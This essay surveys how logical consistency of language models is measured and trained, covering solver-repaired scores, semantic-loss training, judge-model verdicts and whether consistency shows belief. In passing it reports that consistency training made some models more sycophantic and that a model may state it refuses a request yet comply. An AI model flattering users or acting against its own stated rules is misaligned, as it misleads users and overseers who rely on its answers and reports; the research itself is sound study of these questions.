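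These arguments are compatible because finding a conflict is more informative than finding none. If a model accepts some premises and a rule that they imply a conclusion, but rejects the conclusion, it has contradicted itself, even if the rule is false. If the graph contains no conflict, the model may be consistent, or it may not have written the rule that would reveal one.

Giving every model the same graph is one way to make scores comparable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Illusions of Confidence?*. For each of 2,000 target facts, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote questions about related facts. Experts helped to check these questions, and about eight per target were kept. They then put the same questions to four Qwen and OLMo models, and scored each model on a target by multiplying its accuracy on the target question by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the related questions.

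This score measures accuracy over a neighbourhood of facts rather than logical consistency, so a coherent but false view would score badly. It did predict how well a model's correct answers held up when Xu and colleagues showed the model misleading discussion from other agents. They used facts that the model had answered correctly every time. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 16.0 points on the 35% of facts with the highest neighbourhood scores and by 25.7 points on the 35% with the lowest. A tested model could not raise its score by writing easier questions, because a different model wrote them and people checked them.

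## What the scores say about the model

### Raw scores, repaired scores and repair distance

Papers use "consistency" for three different quantities. The raw score describes the answers a model gave. The repaired score describes the answers after a solver has changed some of them. Repair distance is the number of answers changed in the smallest repair.

The whale model has a raw score of 0.44 and a repair distance of 2. Its repaired score depends on *w*, the penalty that the experimenter sets for breaking a rule.

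| *w* | Answers the solver changes | Raw score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

If the rules are hard, the solver never leaves one broken, so even answers from coin tosses become perfectly consistent.

The solver looks for the lowest total penalty for broken rules and changed answers. The repaired score is the share of applicable rules that are not broken, which is nearly the same quantity. A high repaired score therefore shows mainly that the penalties for breaking rules were large enough. This applies to the scores of about 96% that *BeliefBank* and REFLEX reached. ConCoRD is a partial exception, because its solver used estimated relations while its score was based on hand-made rules. As with the case files, accuracy after repair is a fairer test.

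Kassner and colleagues say *BeliefBank*'s gains belong to "the overall system". The model itself is unchanged, so without the solver it would give the same answers as before. Calanzone and colleagues add that a solver can guarantee consistency within one call but not between calls. If two groups of questions in separate calls both include "a whale is a fish", the solver may accept the statement in one and reject it in the other.

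### Training a model on the rules

Calanzone and colleagues tried to make the model itself consistent, so that it would not need a solver afterwards. They trained it with a semantic loss, a penalty that depends on how much probability the model gives to combinations of answers that satisfy a rule:

loss = −ln(total probability of the combinations that satisfy the rule)

If the model assigns probability *p* to the condition of an implication and *q* to its conclusion, and we treat the two as independent, the loss is −ln(1 − *p*(1 − *q*)). For the rule *lungs → breathes air*, the whale model has *p* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.40, which gives a loss of 0.78. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce this loss.

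The model could bring this loss to zero by denying that whales have lungs. To prevent this, the researchers also provided the correct label for the condition. If the label is "true", only the case where both statements are true counts, and the loss becomes −ln(*pq*), or 1.02 for the whale. Denying *lungs* now increases the loss. But this version amounts to teaching the model two facts, that whales have lungs and that they breathe air. Because the rules supply extra labels, some of the gain in consistency comes from learning more facts.

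The researchers trained Macaw-large on facts about seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and tested it on *BeliefBank*'s 85 other animals and plants. Both sets used the same rules, so the test shows transfer to new subjects but not to new rules. Without this training, the model had an F1 of 0.81 and a consistency of 0.83.

| Facts used in training | F1, ordinary training | F1, semantic loss | Consistency, ordinary training | Consistency, semantic loss |
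|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that serve as conditions | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These are all raw scores, but the paper lists them beside ConCoRD's score of 0.91, which was measured after repair. The comparison is fair between the two systems but not between their models.

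The 5% row, about 54 facts, is the best evidence that the loss improves consistency separately from knowledge. Consistency rose from 0.83 to 0.92 while F1 stayed at 0.81. With more facts, ordinary training caught up in consistency and was slightly more accurate.

### Rules and wordings outside the training

Training on one kind of rule did not reliably improve results on another. Llama 2, for example, failed on negations after training on implications. Calanzone and colleagues also trained a version on negations alone, apparently using only the answer words "true/false" and "yes/no", and tested it with four pairs of answer words. The table gives the share of statements for which the model answered differently about the statement and its negation.

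| Answer words | Trained on negations | Trained on negations and implications |
|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| yes / no | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| correct / incorrect | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| right / wrong | 0.00 | 0.78 |

The model trained only on negations had learned something that depended on the answer words. The scoring program counted unreadable answers as "false", so the scores near zero may come from these rather than from contradictions. The model's consistency on implications was 0.28 with the two familiar pairs of words, almost the same as before training (0.30 and 0.29). Training on both negations and implications carried over to the new words much better.

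The scores for contrapositives are harder to trust. The model trained on implications scored 0.07 with two of the four pairs of words and 0.96 with the other two, although its F1 and negation scores were nearly the same with all four. Such similar F1 and negation scores imply that its answers were nearly identical, so its contrapositive scores should have been too.

The researchers also tested the trained models on EntailmentBank, a set of science arguments, but the results do not show that consistency transferred to new material. Every statement in the test is true, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 1.00. The untrained Llama 2 scored 0.87 on single steps and 0.63 on arguments up to five steps deep, while the version trained on implications scored 0.98 at every depth. With the answers "yes" and "no", that version answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to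 none, and the other 78 answers were unreadable. The model trained only on negations scored 0.99 in the same way. The test would have been informative if it had included false statements.

A test with ConceptNet gave better evidence. After training on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and cars, Llama 2 answered questions about 432 narrower ones. Its F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and its consistency on implications from 0.63 to 0.80, though its score on contrapositives fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

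Calanzone and colleagues checked general ability only by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. It rose from 52.3 to 62.2 after training on all the rules, and to 116.9 after ordinary training on facts. They conclude that their method does not harm fluency, but a 19% rise is noticeable. For Llama 3.1, they report a perplexity of 78.22 both before and after training, which is very unlikely if the weights changed. They did not test whether the models became worse at other tasks.

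### Which answer should change

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train on relations between answers much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it cannot penalise two answers for contradicting each other. They propose a function that is 0 for a consistent group of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one. Training could treat this function as a hard constraint, add it to the usual objective as a weighted term, or move the model towards the nearest consistent distribution, much as a projection made the whale model's confidences coherent. They want to keep the usual objective in every case, because a model trained only for consistency could settle on a trivial solution. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user).

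Even with that safeguard, consistency does not determine which of two conflicting answers should change. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a study of models that judge whether a chatbot's reply breaks any rule in a list. They used 500 conversations and 57 rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each of six judges gave a verdict on the whole list and, in separate calls, on each rule alone. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when given the full list.

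When the judges gave an overall verdict and verdicts on single rules in the same response, the verdicts almost always agreed. When the verdicts came from separate calls, they were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. A consistency test can therefore give a much higher score when all the questions are in one prompt than when each is in its own.

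Part of the increase is arithmetic, because a longer list gives more chances for a false alarm in the separate calls. If each rule had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a judge would wrongly flag at least one rule in 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with all 57. But the judges also gave significantly different verdicts inside the list on 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly all of these changes were towards more lenient verdicts.

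Liao and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by training Gemma 4 31B to make its verdicts on the full list match its separate verdicts. They say that training the separate verdicts to match the full-list verdicts would be equally valid. The guidelines have no official correct verdicts, so the test cannot show whether the judges were too lenient with the full list or too strict with single rules.

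*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a similar choice in training a model so that its stated rules predict its behaviour. If a model states that it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies, training can make it either refuse or state a looser rule. Both remove the inconsistency, but the resulting models behave differently.

A model can also become more consistent without outside labels. DebateLab@KIT, a computational philosophy project, trained language models on their own generated texts. This substantially reduced the models' inconsistencies but did not remove them all.

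### Consistency when every option is correct

In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) separated consistency from accuracy by designing multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. They then examined whether a model kept its initial belief as the conversation continued. A model cannot do well on this test merely by knowing more facts. The design also separates changes of belief from other errors, such as faulty reasoning or a bias towards certain options.

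Further training on code and mathematics improved belief consistency, but larger size alone did not. The models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that belief consistency is not necessarily linked to superficial consistency, by which they appear to mean having no visible logical errors. If so, a violation rate is closer to a measure of superficial consistency, and it could get worse while a model's underlying view became more stable.

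A model's answers can be jointly satisfiable without a fixed belief behind them. Suppose a player in a guessing game is supposed to secretly choose an animal and answer questions about it. The player can make sure that all the answers fit at least one animal without ever choosing one. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models keep to an unstated goal over a long conversation. They report that current models often lack a stable internal representation to anchor their responses.

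Earlier research found that larger models were more consistent. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) tested OpenAI models on number sequences with several valid continuations, such as 1, 2, 4, which can continue with 8 if each number doubles or with 7 if the steps grow by one. Consistency across contexts rose rapidly from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared how much models changed their probabilities after seeing evidence with the change that probability theory requires. Across five model families, larger and more capable models came closer to the correct change.

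These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Tsujimura and colleagues. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in its training as well as its size, and the three studies measure different things. Changing an answer during a conversation is also not always a fault. Some new information should change a model's answer, as Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*

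### From coherent answers to beliefs

A consistency score could support the claim that a model has beliefs through an argument with four premises:

1. The model's own answers to a large and varied set of questions can nearly all be true together.
2. The test did not produce this consistency, for example through a solver, undemanding rules or constant answers.
3. The best explanation is that the model represents the subject in one particular way and uses that representation to answer.
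4. A representation that plays this role is a belief.

Experiments can support premises 1 and 2. A repaired score cannot support premise 1, because the consistent answers are not the model's own. The EntailmentBank result does not support premise 2, because constant answers would have scored just as well. Supporting premise 1 also requires testing more than one wording, since a model can be consistent when the answer choices are "yes" and "no" but not when they are "right" and "wrong".

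Premise 3 is harder to defend. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that many things other than belief are coherent. A model could track what most Westerners believe, or what is true and easy to verify online, and its answers would fit together well. A model playing a medieval astronomer could also give consistent answers about a sun that circles the earth.

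Training makes the explanation even less certain. Hase and colleagues edited a model's answers to questions whose paraphrases had received completely inconsistent answers. After the edit, 77.1% of the comparisons between paraphrases were consistent. The edit may have given the model a belief, or it may only have made the answers match.

Premise 4 depends on what a belief is. We can find out what a person thinks is likely by offering a choice of bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, however, read and alter everything that happens inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. Researchers can use a probe, a small separate program, to estimate from the network's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling what the probe finds belief-like, each of which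 is a matter of degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Support from a consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on settled questions | none |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent, survives rephrasing and extends to combined sentences | partial |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | none |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | none |

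A consistency score is only partial evidence of coherence because it measures a model's answers, while the coherence criterion applies to an internal representation. The other criteria matter too, because any one criterion is too weak alone. One set of probes was over 80% accurate on common facts but only 40% to 60% accurate when the data included negated sentences. Another method searched for coherence instead and was also fragile.

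Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers alter its activity so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, the advice should get worse. If the advice stays the same, the model was probably not using that representation.

Uniformity is the most debatable requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because researchers could do little with a representation that works differently for every subject. They accept that a model without uniformity could still track the truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense.

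Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that belief requires no such representation, and that what someone believes depends entirely on their actual and possible behaviour and their conscious experience. On this view, a model's answers are part of what would make it a believer, not just evidence of something hidden. But possible behaviour includes actions as well as replies to every rephrasing and follow-up question, so six answers about a whale cover very little of it. If a model said that whales breathe air but designed a whale tank with no access to the surface, we would have reason to doubt that it believed this, however consistent its answers were.

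The two positions are closer than they first appear. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They look inside models because they think behavioural evidence is too limited. Both positions require far more evidence than a consistency score.

Inconsistent answers support a firmer conclusion than consistent ones. If a model interprets the questions correctly but answers that a whale is both a mammal and a fish, no single coherent view of whales can explain its answers. The model may have no settled view, or it may switch between several.

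### What a report should state

Scores can change with the list of rules, the size of the set, the wording and the solver, so readers need these details to interpret a score. They also need to know whether the model answered in one call or several, and how the program scored cases where no rule applied. If the experimenters tuned the weights on labelled answers, they should say how many answers they used and whether any came from the test.

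A complete report on the whale model, whose answers are invented, could look like this:

| Detail | The whale model |
|---|---|
| Source and number of constraints | 9 hand-written rules, with 2 exclusions listed in both directions |
| Closed under chaining | no, 3 more rules follow |
| Size of the set | 6 answers about one animal |
| "Unknown" | not an option |
| Weights | hard rules, raw confidences as the cost of changing answers, no tuning |
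| Raw result | consistency 0.44, not satisfiable |
| Repair distance | 2 |
| Repaired result | consistency 1.00, after 3 changes with a total cost of 1.75 |
| Coin tosses | consistency about 0.5, satisfiable 20% of the time, average repair distance 1.2 |
| Always "true" | consistency 0.56, not satisfiable, repair distance 2 |
| Always "false" | no rule applies, satisfiable, repair distance 0 |

If a model is allowed to answer "unknown", the report should also give the share of such answers and the score for answering "unknown" every time. Experimenters should run the baselines through the same solver as the model's answers. In this example, every baseline would satisfy all nine rules after repair, so the repaired score of 1.00 is no evidence about the model. The raw score of 0.44 is more informative because it is lower than the 0.56 a program would score by answering "true" to every question.
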